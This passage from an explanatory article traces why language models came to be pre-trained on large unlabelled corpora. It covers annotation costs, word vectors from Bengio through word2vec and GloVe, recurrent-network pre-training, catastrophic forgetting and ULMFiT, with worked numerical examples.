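# Why pre-training on large unannotated corpora became the standard way to build capable language models

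## What pre-training is, and why annotated text is scarce

Pre-training is the first, general stage of training a neural network. The settings the network learns in this stage become the starting point for later, narrower training, which may teach the same network to sort film reviews, translate or act as a chatbot. In language processing, pre-training nearly always means training the network to predict words in a very large collection of unlabeled text. Most of the best current systems rely on this method, as Xiao and Zhu note in their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2026).

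Until about 2018, researchers usually picked a task, paid people to label examples of it, and trained a separate network on those examples. Many reused a ready-made table of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent individual words) but trained the rest of the network from scratch. The first argument for changing this was that networks were growing faster than the supply of labelled text.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

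A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers in that series that training can adjust are called parameters, or weights, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. The smaller version of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, has 110 million. Training normally begins with random parameter values. The network makes a prediction, a formula called the loss measures how far off it was, and a procedure called gradient descent shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This process repeats many thousands of times, each time with another batch of examples.

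Text enters the network as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to choose them, starts with single characters and repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a corpus to the vocabulary as a new unit, until the vocabulary is as large as the designer wants. This keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones into pieces. In *Lecture 9* of Stanford's course on language processing, Hashimoto gives the example of "learn", which stays in one piece, and the misspelling "laern", which splits into "la" and "ern". As a rule of thumb, a token of English is about three quarters of a word.

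Language modelling is the task of predicting the next token from those before it. Consider the sentence "Rain fell on the empty street." No annotator has touched it, and yet it holds five small problems with known answers. Cover everything after "Rain", and the right answer is "fell"; uncover "fell", and the right answer is "on". Training of this kind, in which the answers come from the data itself, is self-supervised learning. Suppose that a half-trained model gave the correct words the following (invented) probabilities, with each word counted as one token and the full stop left out:

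| Text so far | Next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | fell | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Rain fell | on | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Rain fell on | the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Rain fell on the | empty | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Rain fell on the empty | street | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The loss is the average of the last column:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before t)

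Here N is 5, the column adds up to 9.90, and the loss is 1.98. Raising the number e to that power gives about 7.2, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely words. The word "empty" added the most to the loss. If a training step raised its probability from 0.02 to 0.04 and left the others alone, the loss would fall to 1.84. A model that had learned nothing and gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 40,000 would have a loss of 10.6. Masked language modelling, a variant, hides tokens inside a passage and has the model predict them from the text on both sides; the scoring works the same way.

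A 200-word film review has a single sentiment label, favourable or unfavourable, but its raw text provides about 200 prediction problems, some of which require much more than grammar. Hashimoto gives examples of sentences with a gap to fill. One requires knowing which Californian town Stanford University is in, and another requires the next term of the Fibonacci sequence. In a third, a reviewer says that the popcorn and the drink were the only value in two hours at the cinema, and then writes "The movie was", followed by the gap. A model that fills this gap well has in effect classified the review, although nobody labelled it.

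### Fine-tuning, training from scratch, and overfitting

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pre-trained model on data for a particular use. To build a sentiment classifier, for instance, an engineer puts a small new output layer with random weights on top of the pre-trained network and trains the whole on labelled reviews. Hashimoto writes the procedure as two minimisations. Pre-training searches for parameters θ that make the prediction loss L_pretrain(θ) small, and ends at some point θ̂. Fine-tuning then searches for parameters that make the loss on the new task, L_finetune(θ), small, and it begins the search at θ̂. Training from scratch is the second search alone, begun at a random point. (With the largest models a user can often skip fine-tuning and describe the task in a prompt.)

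The starting point of the search matters most when there are few labelled examples, because of the risk of overfitting. A network overfits when it learns coincidences in its training examples, such as a name that happens to appear only in the favourable reviews, and then does badly on new examples. Researchers detect this by holding back some labelled data and comparing the error on it with the error on the training set. The more parameters (adjustable numbers) a network has for each training example, the more easily it can fit such coincidences. A standard dataset for recognising paraphrases has about 3,700 training pairs, and the smaller BERT has some 30,000 parameters per pair.

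This constraint shaped the networks people built. In their survey *Pre-trained Models for Natural Language Processing*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2020) observe that deep learning had improved language tasks less than it had improved computer vision, and they attribute this mainly to small labelled datasets. Early neural models for many language tasks had only one to three layers because deeper ones overfitted.

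### How much annotated text there was

The table below shows how small the training sets were for some of the best-known annotated datasets of the 2000s and 2010s. The counts come from three papers published as pre-training took hold: *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which combined nine existing English tasks into one benchmark; *Learned in Translation* (McCann, Bradbury and colleagues, 2017); and *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018).

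| Set | Task | Training examples | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | Decide which noun a pronoun stands for | 634 | Puzzles built by hand |
| RTE | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 2,500 | Four research competitions, pooled |
| MRPC | Decide whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,700 | Human judges |
| TREC-6 | Decide what type of answer a question needs | 5,500 | Annotators |
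| CoLA | Decide whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 | Books and articles by linguists |
| IMDb | Decide whether a film review is favourable | 25,000 | Reviewers' own ratings |
| SQuAD | Find the answer to a question in a paragraph | 87,600 | Questions written by annotators |
| MNLI | Decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 393,000 | Crowd workers |
| Yelp (five classes) | Predict the rating of a review | 650,000 | Reviewers' own ratings |
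| WMT 2017 | Translate between English and German | about 7 million | Existing translations |

The list includes some small datasets partly because Wang and colleagues deliberately chose several tasks with little data. They expected that a separate model for each task, with no pre-training or other outside knowledge, would become uncompetitive on them. But they created none of the nine datasets from scratch for the benchmark. Researchers already considered these problems worthwhile, and for some of them only a few thousand examples existed.

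Most of the larger entries use labels that somebody produced for another reason. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), who introduced the IMDb set in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, point out that many online documents already carry a sentiment annotation in the form of a star rating. The project's page for the *Large Movie Review Dataset* offers 25,000 labelled reviews for training, another 25,000 for testing, and further unlabelled reviews. Translation is the extreme case, because governments, publishers and companies already translate documents for people to read. McCann and colleagues list European Parliament proceedings and European Union press releases among the sources of their 7 million sentence pairs. People have no such reason to paraphrase a news report sentence by sentence, so Dolan and Brockett (2005) had to build the paraphrase set MRPC by searching news stories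 for likely pairs with software and then having people judge each one. The judges accepted 67 percent of the 5,801 pairs as equivalent in meaning.

Crowd workers could produce more annotated examples for some tasks, as they did for MNLI. This worked best when an ordinary reader could give the answer quickly.

### What a label costs

The labor of annotation is best documented for the Penn Treebank, a corpus that the University of Pennsylvania annotated for grammar between 1989 and 1992. In their 1993 account of the project, Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz report an experiment in which four annotators tagged every word with its part of speech. All four had graduate training in linguistics, and each first practiced correcting tags for fifteen hours and assigning them for six. Tagging by hand took them an average of 44 minutes per 1,000 words. When they corrected a program's tags instead,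 they needed 20 minutes, and their rate of disagreement with one another fell from 7.2 to 4.1 percent of the words.

By November 1992 the project had tagged 4.9 million tokens for part of speech. At the faster rate of 20 minutes per 1,000 words, that is about 1,600 hours, or most of one person's working year, which a university can afford. Marking the structure of phrases and clauses took longer. After three or four months of experience, annotators worked at speeds from about 750 words an hour to well over 1,000. At the slower speed, the 2.9 million tokens annotated this way would take about another 3,800 hours. Much larger corpora are impractical to annotate by hand. BERT's pre-training text had 3.3 billion words, and tagging all of it for part of speech at 20 minutes per 1,000 words would take 1.1 million hours, or about 550 years of full-time work, to produce tags for a single, fairly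 easy task.

Paying for more annotation time does not remove disagreement over the right label. For TREC-6, Li and Roth, in *Learning Question Classifiers*, had annotators sort questions by the type of answer needed, using 6 broad classes and 50 fine ones. The question of what bats eat could be labelled food, plant or animal, but the annotators had to choose one, which Li and Roth concede may cause slight problems in training. Their system put 71.0 percent of the test questions in the correct fine class when trained on 1,000 questions, and 84.2 percent when trained on 5,500. On the broad classes, accuracy had stopped improving by 3,000 questions, at about 91 percent. The number of labels needed therefore depends on how fine the distinctions are, and fine distinctions are also the ones on which annotators hesitate. Labelled data is even scarcer in specialised fields, and *AMMUS*, a survey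 of pre-trained models by Kalyan, Rajasekharan and Sangeetha (2021), describes medicine and law as very short of it.

### Unannotated text, then and now

Raw text needs no annotation, and researchers quickly took advantage of how much of it there was. Howard and Ruder described it as available "in near-unlimited quantities for most domains and languages". Their own 2018 pre-training corpus contained 28,595 Wikipedia articles, or 103 million words. That same year, OpenAI trained the first GPT model on BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 books. BERT's pre-training corpus combined the 800 million words of BooksCorpus with 2.5 billion words from English Wikipedia.

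Those amounts are tiny by current standards. Hashimoto lists DCLM-pool, a 2024 collection of web text from which researchers select training data, at 240 trillion tokens. That is roughly 180 trillion words, or more than 50,000 times what BERT was trained on. He also cites an estimate of 510 trillion tokens for the entire indexed web. This supply is finite, which has become a concern for the largest models. By comparison, he puts SQuAD 2.0, a later edition of the question-answering set in the table above, at under 50 million tokens, ten million times less than the indexed web. He is comparing a single annotated dataset with the whole web, but closing the gap would take millions of datasets that size. Text that is easy to collect can still be disputed. BooksCorpus came from ebooks scraped off the internet, and Hashimoto calls it "highly controversial".

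### The argument, and what it leaves to experiment

Qiu and colleagues combine these facts into an argument for pre-training in a passage of their survey headed "Why Pre-training?". The number of parameters in models has grown rapidly, and a larger model needs a much larger dataset to train all its parameters properly and avoid overfitting. (Scaling laws, fitted formulas that came to prominence in 2020, estimate how much larger.) For most language tasks, annotation is too expensive to produce a labelled dataset of that size, especially when the labels concern syntax or meaning. Large unlabelled corpora are relatively easy to build, so it makes sense to learn a good representation of language from raw text first and then use it for the tasks with few labels.

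The conclusion also depends on an assumption, which Xiao and Zhu state openly, that a model pre-trained on one task can adapt effectively to another. If a network became excellent at predicting the next word but learned nothing that helped it recognise paraphrases, 240 trillion tokens of raw text would be less useful for that task than another thousand labelled pairs. The scarcity of labels alone also does not determine what to pre-train on. Computer vision researchers had for years pre-trained models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and translation offered language researchers a similar option.

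Qiu and colleagues claim three advantages for pre-training on a huge text corpus. Kalyan and colleagues repeat all three and add a practical one, that a pre-trained model needs fewer labelled examples.

1. **General representations.** The model learns features of language that help with many downstream tasks, meaning the tasks to which people later adapt it. If this is right, a single pre-trained model should beat models trained from scratch on tasks that look quite unlike word prediction.
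2. **A better starting point.** Fine-tuning from pre-trained weights usually generalises better and converges faster, that is, it needs fewer training steps before the loss stops falling. Both are measurable with the same network and the same labelled data, started once from pre-trained weights and once from random ones.
3. **Regularisation.** This is the general name for anything that restrains a model from fitting the accidents of a small training set. A pure regulariser would lower the error on new examples without lowering the loss on the training examples, whereas a starting point that simply made the search easier should lower both.

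## Word vectors: reusing one layer of a network, 2003 to 2014

The first part of a language network that researchers reused was its bottom layer, which converts each word into a list of numbers. A tagger that stores words only as separate dictionary entries cannot apply what it learns about one word to another. If "sleet" never occurs in its labelled examples, it learns nothing about that word, even if "snow" occurs often. Raw text can fill this gap because "sleet" and "snow" appear near the same words, such as "falling" and "delays".

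In linguistics, the distributional hypothesis is the idea that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. The simplest way to apply it is to count nearby words. *Word representations* (Turian, Ratinov and Bengio, 2010) describes HAL, a system from the 1990s that did this with 160 million words of text. For each of 70,000 words, HAL counted which words occurred up to ten places to its left or right. This gave every word a row of 140,000 counts, and HAL kept the 200 columns that varied most. Words with similar rows should be related in meaning or grammar.

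### A language model that learns its own vectors

In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues instead obtained the vectors by predicting the next word. The usual language models of the time were n-gram models, which are tables of how often each word follows the one or two words before it. Longer contexts were impractical because a full table for ten-word sequences over a vocabulary of 100,000 words would need about 10^50 entries. The tables also could not use similarity between words. Seeing "The cat is walking in the bedroom" in the training text should make "A dog was running in a room" more probable, but an n-gram model cannot connect the two sentences.

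Their network contains a table with a row of 30 to 100 numbers for each of about 17,000 words. To predict the next word, it looks up the rows of the preceding words, joins them end to end, passes them through a hidden layer and computes a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Training adjusts all the parameters together, including the rows it looked up. Because "cat" and "dog" precede similar words, and small changes in a row cause only small changes in the prediction, their rows tend to end up close together. Training on a sentence about cats then also affects the predictions for sentences about dogs.

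Trained on 800,000 words of the Brown corpus, the best n-gram model had a perplexity (the number e raised to the power of the loss) of 312 on the test text. The network reached 276 alone and 252 when averaged with an n-gram model. On 14 million words of news the gap was smaller, 109 against 117 for the n-gram model. Five passes through the news text took three weeks on 40 processors. The output layer accounted for about 99.7 percent of the arithmetic, because it had to score every word in the vocabulary for each prediction. Bengio and colleagues used the vectors to build a better language model and did not seek them for their own sake.

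### Moving the vectors to other tasks

Collobert and Weston (2008), in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, wanted the vectors themselves, so they could drop the costly probabilities. They took windows of 11 words from Wikipedia and made a corrupted copy of each by replacing the middle word with a random one. The network gave both versions a score f, and training minimised

max(0, 1 − f(real window) + f(corrupted window))

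The loss is zero when the real window scores at least one point higher than the corrupted one. Otherwise, it is the amount by which the gap falls short of one point, so scores of 2.3 for the real window and 1.9 for the corrupted one give a loss of 0.6. Collobert later compared this ranking task to a procedure that the linguist Zellig Harris described in 1968, which varies one word of a short sentence and grades how acceptable each substitute is. Training on 631 million words took about a week on one computer.

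The main test was semantic role labelling, which means marking who did what to whom in a sentence. When the network trained only on about a million labelled words, its error rose as the vectors grew longer, from 16.5 percent of words with 15 numbers per vector to 18.4 percent with 100, as one would expect from overfitting. When the network started from the Wikipedia vectors and continued to train on the ranking task alongside role labelling, the error stayed between 14.3 and 14.5 percent at every length. Labelled data from other tasks helped less. The best alternative combined three tagging tasks with related word pairs from WordNet, a hand-built database of about 150,000 words, and reached 14.8 percent.

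Collobert, Weston and colleagues separated the two stages in a longer paper, *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011). They trained vectors on 852 million words of Wikipedia and Reuters news, copied them into the bottom layer of a new network, and trained that network on labelled data alone. The table compares this network with the same network started from random vectors. Part-of-speech tagging is scored by accuracy. The other scores are F1, which combines the share of marked items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system found.

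| Task | Labelled training words | Random vectors | Pre-trained vectors | Benchmark system with hand-designed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 912,000 | 96.37 | 97.20 | 97.24 |
| Chunking (finding short phrases) | 212,000 | 90.33 | 93.63 | 94.29 |
| Named entities (people, places and so on) | 204,000 | 81.47 | 88.67 | 89.31 |
| Semantic role labelling | 950,000 | 70.99 | 74.15 | 77.92 |

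Pre-training closed 39 percent of the gap to a perfect score for named entities and 34 percent for chunking, but only 23 percent for part-of-speech tagging and 11 percent for role labelling. The two tasks with the least labelled text gained the most. This is consistent with the argument that pre-training helps most when labelled text is scarce, but four tasks that differ in many other ways are not enough to establish it.

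The labelled text was probably insufficient because most of the word vectors received very little training. The table held 100,000 vectors of 50 numbers each, or 5 million parameters, but 15 percent of the words accounted for about 90 percent of the newspaper text. After training on role labels alone, the nearest neighbours of "France" included "persuade" and "Blackstock". After pre-training on Wikipedia, they were "Austria", "Belgium" and "Germany".

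Collobert and colleagues also suggested that still larger corpora would help, because adding the Reuters text and three weeks of training had raised the named-entity score from 87.58 to 88.67. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the chunking score did not improve and the Reuters collection contains the articles used in the named-entity benchmark. Turian and colleagues point out this overlap in their own work with the collection.

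### A comparison with an older method

Turian and colleagues tested whether such vectors would also help systems that already had good hand-designed features. They compared two kinds of neural word vector with Brown clusters, a 1992 method that sorts words into a hierarchy of groups by the words directly beside them. They built all three from the same 37 million words of Reuters news.

In named-entity recognition, the F1 score rose from 84.4 with neither word vectors nor clusters to 88.0 with Collobert and Weston's type of vector, 88.1 with Mnih and Hinton's type, and 88.5 with Brown clusters. Combining the clusters with Collobert and Weston's type of vector gave 89.3. In chunking, each method added 0.2 to 0.3 points to a starting score of 93.8. Most of the benefit therefore came from the unlabelled text, and extracting it did not require a neural network. The clusters did better on rare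 words, whose vectors had received too few updates to move far from their random starting values.

The overlap between the Reuters text and the benchmark could have inflated these gains. But on a separate set of documents, MUC7, the score rose more, from 67.5 to about 75.5 with either type of vector and to 78.8 with clusters.

Some other ways of using unlabelled text were more accurate than word vectors. On chunking, a method by Suzuki and Isozaki scored 95.15 with a billion unlabelled words, whereas Turian's best combination scored 94.35. But Suzuki and Isozaki's method required a particular kind of model and training procedure, while word vectors could be added to almost any existing system as extra features. Turian and colleagues also put their vectors online for others to download. Training was still slow, with the Collobert and Weston vectors taking a few weeks. Turian's group had to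 retract an earlier negative result about those vectors after training them for longer.

### Word2vec, step by step

In 2013 a group at Google greatly reduced the computation needed for training by removing the hidden layer. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) learned good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. Later that year, in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) improved skip-gram, one of the models from the first paper, and released the code as word2vec.

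Skip-gram first turns the text into pairs of a centre word and a word near it. With a window of two words on either side, "Rain fell on the empty street" produces 18 pairs, including (street, empty) and (street, the). The model predicts the second word of each pair from the first. Every word has two vectors, v for when it is the centre word and u for when it is the neighbour. The dot product u·v, found by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding the results, measures how well a pair fits together.

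Turning that score into a probability would require the dot products for every other word in the vocabulary, the same expense that had slowed the 2003 model. Negative sampling avoids this by training the model to tell real pairs from random ones. For each real pair, the program draws k random "noise" words and increases the value of

ln σ(u_real · v) + Σ ln σ(−u_noise · v)

The sum runs over the k noise words, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 noise words useful for small corpora and 2 to 5 sufficient for large ones. They drew the words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 10,000 times as common as another is drawn only 1,000 times as often.

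Consider one update for the pair (street, empty), with "piano" as the only noise word, invented vectors of two numbers each, and a step size of 0.1. The dot product of "street" and "empty" is 0, and σ(0) is 0.50, where the ideal is 1. For "street" and "piano" the dot product is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, where the ideal is 0. The errors are therefore 0.50 and 0.73. Differentiating the objective gives three changes, all computed from the old values:

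- add 0.1 × 0.50 × v_street to u_empty
- subtract 0.1 × 0.73 × v_street from u_piano
- add 0.1 × (0.50 × u_empty − 0.73 × u_piano) to v_street

| Vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| v_street | (1.000, 1.000) | (0.952, 0.975) |
| u_empty | (0.500, −0.500) | (0.550, −0.450) |
| u_piano | (1.000, 0.000) | (0.927, −0.073) |

The value for the real pair rises from 0.50 to 0.52, and the value for the noise pair falls from 0.73 to 0.69. Since "road" also occurs beside "empty", similar updates push its vector in the same direction, and over many pairs the vectors for "street" and "road" move close together. With five noise words, an update changes only seven vectors, while the vocabulary in the main experiments had 692,000 words.

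The program also skips most occurrences of very common words. At the usual setting, it discards about 98.6 percent of the occurrences of a word that makes up 5 percent of the text. On a billion words of news, skipping them cut training time from 38 minutes to 14 without reducing accuracy on the paper's analogy test. One task in such a test is to find the word whose vector is nearest to Berlin − Germany + France, and the correct answer is "Paris". The best versions answered 61 percent of the questions correctly. The paper has no results for tagging or classification, so it does not show whether the vectors are useful in other systems.

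### GloVe

*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) went back to counting how often each pair of words occurs together in the whole corpus. It then fits vectors to the logarithms of those counts, whereas skip-gram processes each pair as it comes up in the text. GloVe gives less weight to rare pairs, whose counts are noisy, and skips pairs that never occur. Differences between its vectors are meant to capture how much more likely a word is to appear near one word than near another. In a corpus of 6 billion tokens, for example, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", "gas" was about 12 times as likely to appear near "steam" as near "ice", and "fashion" was about equally likely to appear near either. Pennington and colleagues show that the skip-gram objective can be rewritten in terms of the same counts, so the two methods differ mainly in how they weight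 and fit them. On 6 billion tokens, GloVe answered 71.7 percent of the analogy questions correctly and skip-gram 69.1 percent.

### Why word vectors spread

Faster training let researchers use far more text. Mikolov and colleagues reported that Collobert's vectors had taken two months to train and Turian's a few weeks, while a skip-gram model with longer vectors trained on more than 30 billion words in one day. They attributed the skip-gram model's better lists of words with similar vectors partly to its larger corpus. In a test of analogies between phrases, cutting the training text from 33 billion words to 6 billion lowered accuracy from 72 to 66 percent.

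Most users, however, did not have to train the vectors themselves. Pennington and colleagues released finished vectors along with their code, and a group with a small labelled dataset could load such a file into the first layer of its own network, so the slow stage had to happen only once. By comparison, Collobert's chunking network trained on its labelled data in about an hour. *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* (The Gradient, 2018) attributes word2vec's adoption to its efficiency and ease of use when hardware was slower and support for deep learning was limited. It puts the typical gain at two to three percentage points on tasks with little training data.

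### One vector per word, and one layer per network

A word has the same vector in every sentence. The "seal" on an envelope and the "seal" on a beach share one vector, which training moves toward the neighbours of both. Qiu and colleagues list this as a main limitation of such vectors, along with the lack of vectors for words outside the vocabulary. Mikolov's group addressed a related problem, that "Air Canada" means more than "air" plus "Canada", by treating frequent phrases as single words. This doesn't separate the senses of a single word, which requires a representation that changes with the sentence, as in the later model ELMo.

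The other limit was that every layer above the first still had to learn from labelled data alone. These layers were a small part of Collobert's part-of-speech tagger, with fewer than 100,000 parameters compared with 5 million in the word table. But they had to learn how words combine, for example that "not" reverses the "good" that follows it. The Gradient compares this to a vision model that can already detect edges but has to learn shapes and objects from scratch, and says that such language systems still needed a huge number of examples to perform well.

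Collobert's language model had a hidden layer that was trained together with the word vectors for weeks on raw text, but the taggers used only the vectors. By 2015, other researchers were transferring the whole network and comparing the results with word2vec.

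## Pre-training a whole recurrent network: two experiments of 2015 and 2018

In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015), Google researchers Dai and Le pre-trained almost all of a text classifier on raw text. In 2018, Howard and Ruder got a similar method to work with as few as 100 labelled examples. Both pairs used recurrent networks, a common choice for text at the time.

### How a recurrent network processes a text

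A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time. At each step, it uses the same weights to combine the current token's vector with the hidden state, a list of numbers carried over from the previous step. The hidden state after the last token therefore depends on the whole text, so a classifier can base its decision on it.

Such a network is hard to train on long texts. After a mistake about a review, gradient descent adjusts the network by tracing the error back through every word, and each step multiplies the error signal by some factor. The average IMDb review has 241 words. A factor of 0.9 at every step would shrink the signal to about a hundred-billionth of its original size by the first word, while a factor of 1.1 would make it about nine billion times larger.

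Long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of recurrent network from 1997, reduces the shrinking with a second list of numbers, the cell state, which Olah (2015), in *Understanding LSTM Networks*, compares to a conveyor belt. At each word, the network updates every number in the cell state by the rule

new value = forget gate × old value + input gate × candidate value

The network computes the candidate and the two gates, which lie between 0 and 1, from the current word and the hidden state. With an old value of 2.0, a forget gate of 0.75, an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate of 0.4, the new value is 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.7. As long as the forget gate stays near 1, a number can last for many words almost unchanged, and the error signal can travel back along the same path. In Olah's example, a speaker mentions growing up in France and much later says "I speak fluent", so predicting "French"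 requires information from far back in the text.

### Two pre-training tasks without labels

Dai and Le pre-trained LSTMs either as ordinary language models or as sequence autoencoders, which read a whole document and then reproduce it. Given "Rain fell on the empty street" and an end marker, the autoencoder must output "Rain", "fell" and the rest in order, starting from only its state at the marker. It uses the same weights to read the text and to reproduce it.

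After about 500,000 training steps, Dai and Le copied both the word vectors and the LSTM weights into a classifier, added new output layers, and trained everything on labelled examples. They stopped when the error on held-out examples began to rise. On the IMDb film reviews, they obtained these results:

| Starting weights | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| All random | 13.50 |
| word2vec vectors in the first layer, the rest random | 10.00 |
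| LSTM pre-trained as a language model | 7.64 |
| LSTM pre-trained as an autoencoder | 7.24 |

The best earlier error rate was 7.42%. (The paper's text gives 8.98% for the language model, but its table gives 7.64%, the figure Howard and Ruder quote.) Dai and Le did all the pre-training, including that of the word2vec vectors, on the IMDb collection itself, which has 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Reusing word vectors lowered the error by 3.5 points, and reusing the recurrent layer as well lowered it by another 2.4 to 2.8.

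The networks being compared also differed in size. The LSTM that started with random weights had 512 hidden units and the pre-trained ones had 1,024, because the larger size was hard to train without pre-training. When Dai and Le added units to the randomly started network, or traced errors back through more words, the loss exploded, even with careful limits on the size of the updates. After pre-training with the autoencoder, changing either setting made hardly any difference.

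The pre-trained network also learned quickly and easily to classify all its training reviews correctly. This is evidence that pre-training gave the network a better starting point and did not act purely as regularisation, which would not make the training examples easier to fit. Dai and Le still had to prevent overfitting. They used dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them, and dropped 80 percent of the numbers in the input vectors.

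When Dai and Le trained on the autoencoder and classification tasks together from the start, the error was 14.70 percent, worse than with no pre-training.

The 2015 experiment's results on DBpedia, a set of 560,000 labelled encyclopedia abstracts, show that much of the benefit of pre-training can come from making a network easier to train. An LSTM that read the abstracts letter by letter had an error of 13.64 percent when trained from random weights and 1.50 percent when first pre-trained as a language model. Another method, which trained the network to predict the label at every step and gave later steps more weight, reached 1.32 percent without pre-training. Adding autoencoder pre-training to this method lowered the error only slightly, to 1.23 percent. On 20 Newsgroups, which has only 11,293 training emails, the same method without pre-training had an error of 71.6 percent, while language-model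 pre-training cut the error from 18.0 to 15.3 percent.

Pre-training as an autoencoder gave better results on both sets of film reviews, while language modelling gave better results on 20 Newsgroups and, when each task was used alone, on DBpedia.

### Unlabelled reviews against labelled phrases

Dai and Le also measured how far unlabelled text could replace labels. Their second set of film reviews, from the website Rotten Tomatoes, has about 8,500 training examples with an average of 22 words each. Pre-training on this set alone did not reduce the error, which was 20.3 percent with random weights, 20.3 with the autoencoder and 21.7 with the language model. The error fell to 18.6 percent when they added the unlabelled IMDb reviews to the autoencoder's training text, and to 16.7 percent when they used 7.9 million film reviews from Amazon instead.

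The additional text helped only because the recurrent layer was reused. An LSTM that started from word2vec vectors trained on the same Amazon reviews had an error of 23.3 percent.

Socher, Perelygin and colleagues had earlier approached the same task by adding labels. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013), they split sentences into phrases and collected sentiment labels for 215,154 of them. Of the seven methods that used these labels, the best had an error of 14.6 percent and the others ranged from 16.9 to 20.6 percent. Dai and Le's error of 16.7 percent would rank second among the eight.

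One of the seven, a network called MV-RNN, was also tested without the extra labels. Its error was 21.0 percent without them and 17.1 percent with them. This reduction of 3.9 points is close to the 3.6 points that Dai and Le gained from the Amazon reviews. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different papers, but it suggests that several million unlabelled reviews helped an ordinary network about as much as 200,000 phrase labels did. The best method designed around the labels still had an error about two points lower.

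Pre-training could also help networks that write text. In *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, Ramachandran, Liu and Le (2016) built an English-to-German translator from two LSTM networks, one for the English input and one for the German output. They started each from a language model trained on more than a billion tokens of news in its own language. When they trained the translator on all of the about 4 million translated sentence pairs, pre-training added 2.0 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. With a fifth of the pairs, it added 3.8. Because only the number of labelled examples changed and the task stayed the same, this shows the effect of label scarcity more clearly than a comparison between datasets.

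### Catastrophic forgetting

Fine-tuning can also damage what the network learned in pre-training. The loss for a sentiment classifier depends only on how well the network labels reviews, so gradient descent will change weights to improve the labels even if this ruins the network's ability to predict words. The first steps are especially risky because the new output layer has random weights, which, as Ramachandran and colleagues point out, send random gradients into the pre-trained weights below. With few labelled examples, the network can then lose general knowledge of the language and fit coincidences in the training set instead.

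Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they knew about it long before they pre-trained language models. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on sums that included a one, such as 4 + 1, and then on sums that included a two. After a single round of training on the second set, the network could no longer answer the first set properly. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, notes that this experiment and similar work by Ratcliff are usually credited with bringing the problem to researchers' attention. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) studied more modern networks in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* and found that training with dropout gave the best balance between learning a second task and retaining the first.

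Ramachandran and colleagues dealt with the problem by continuing to train the model on language modelling during fine-tuning, giving the language-modelling loss the same weight as the translation loss. Removing the language-modelling loss reduced translation quality as much as removing the pre-training did.

There was also doubt about whether hidden layers would transfer between unlike tasks. Mou, Meng and colleagues (2016), in *How Transferable are Neural Networks in NLP Applications?*, trained an LSTM on 550,000 film-review examples with sentiment labels and reused its weights on other datasets. On a small set of other film reviews, transfer raised accuracy from 75.1 to 81.4 percent. In sorting questions by the type of answer they need, accuracy fell slightly, from 90.8 to 90.4 percent. When Mou and colleagues froze the transferred layers and trained only a new output layer, accuracy on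 the questions was only 55.6 percent. The recurrent layer had apparently learned features of sentiment that helped little with questions.

Howard and Ruder cite this result to explain why most researchers thought fine-tuning didn't help with language tasks. But Mou's group had pre-trained on labelled sentiment examples, and predicting the next word requires a much wider range of information about a text than classifying its sentiment does.

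### ULMFiT in three stages

Howard and Ruder called their method Universal Language Model Fine-tuning, or ULMFiT. It uses one LSTM network with three layers of 1,150 units for every task, and trains it in three stages.

1. **General pre-training.** The network learns to predict the next word in 103 million words of Wikipedia. This is the most expensive stage, but it has to happen only once.
2. **Language modelling on the text of the task.** The same training continues on, for example, film reviews, with any labels ignored. The network adapts to the vocabulary and style of reviews, which differ from those of an encyclopedia.
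3. **Classification.** Two new layers replace the one that predicted words, and the network trains on the labels. The first new layer receives the final hidden state together with the maximum and the average of the states across the document, because the few words that settle the matter can be anywhere in a long review.

Dai and Le pre-trained on text from the task or a closely related source, without a general stage, so each new subject needed its own pre-training. Howard and Ruder objected that this approach required millions of documents from the same domain. That is true of the best Rotten Tomatoes result, but the IMDb result needed only the 75,000 reviews in the collection.

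Howard and Ruder limited forgetting with three techniques that control how much and how soon each weight can change. The first, discriminative fine-tuning, gives each layer its own learning rate, which sets the size of its training steps. Lower layers hold more general information, so they get smaller rates, each equal to the rate of the layer above divided by 2.6. If the top layer has a rate of 0.01, the next two have rates of about 0.0038 and 0.0015.

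A slanted triangular learning rate rises briefly and then declines slowly during training. In a run of 1,000 steps with a peak of 0.01, the rate starts at about 0.0003, climbs to the peak by step 100, and then declines in a straight line back to 0.0003 at the end. The schedule is meant to move the weights quickly to a suitable region during the short rise and refine them there during the long decline.

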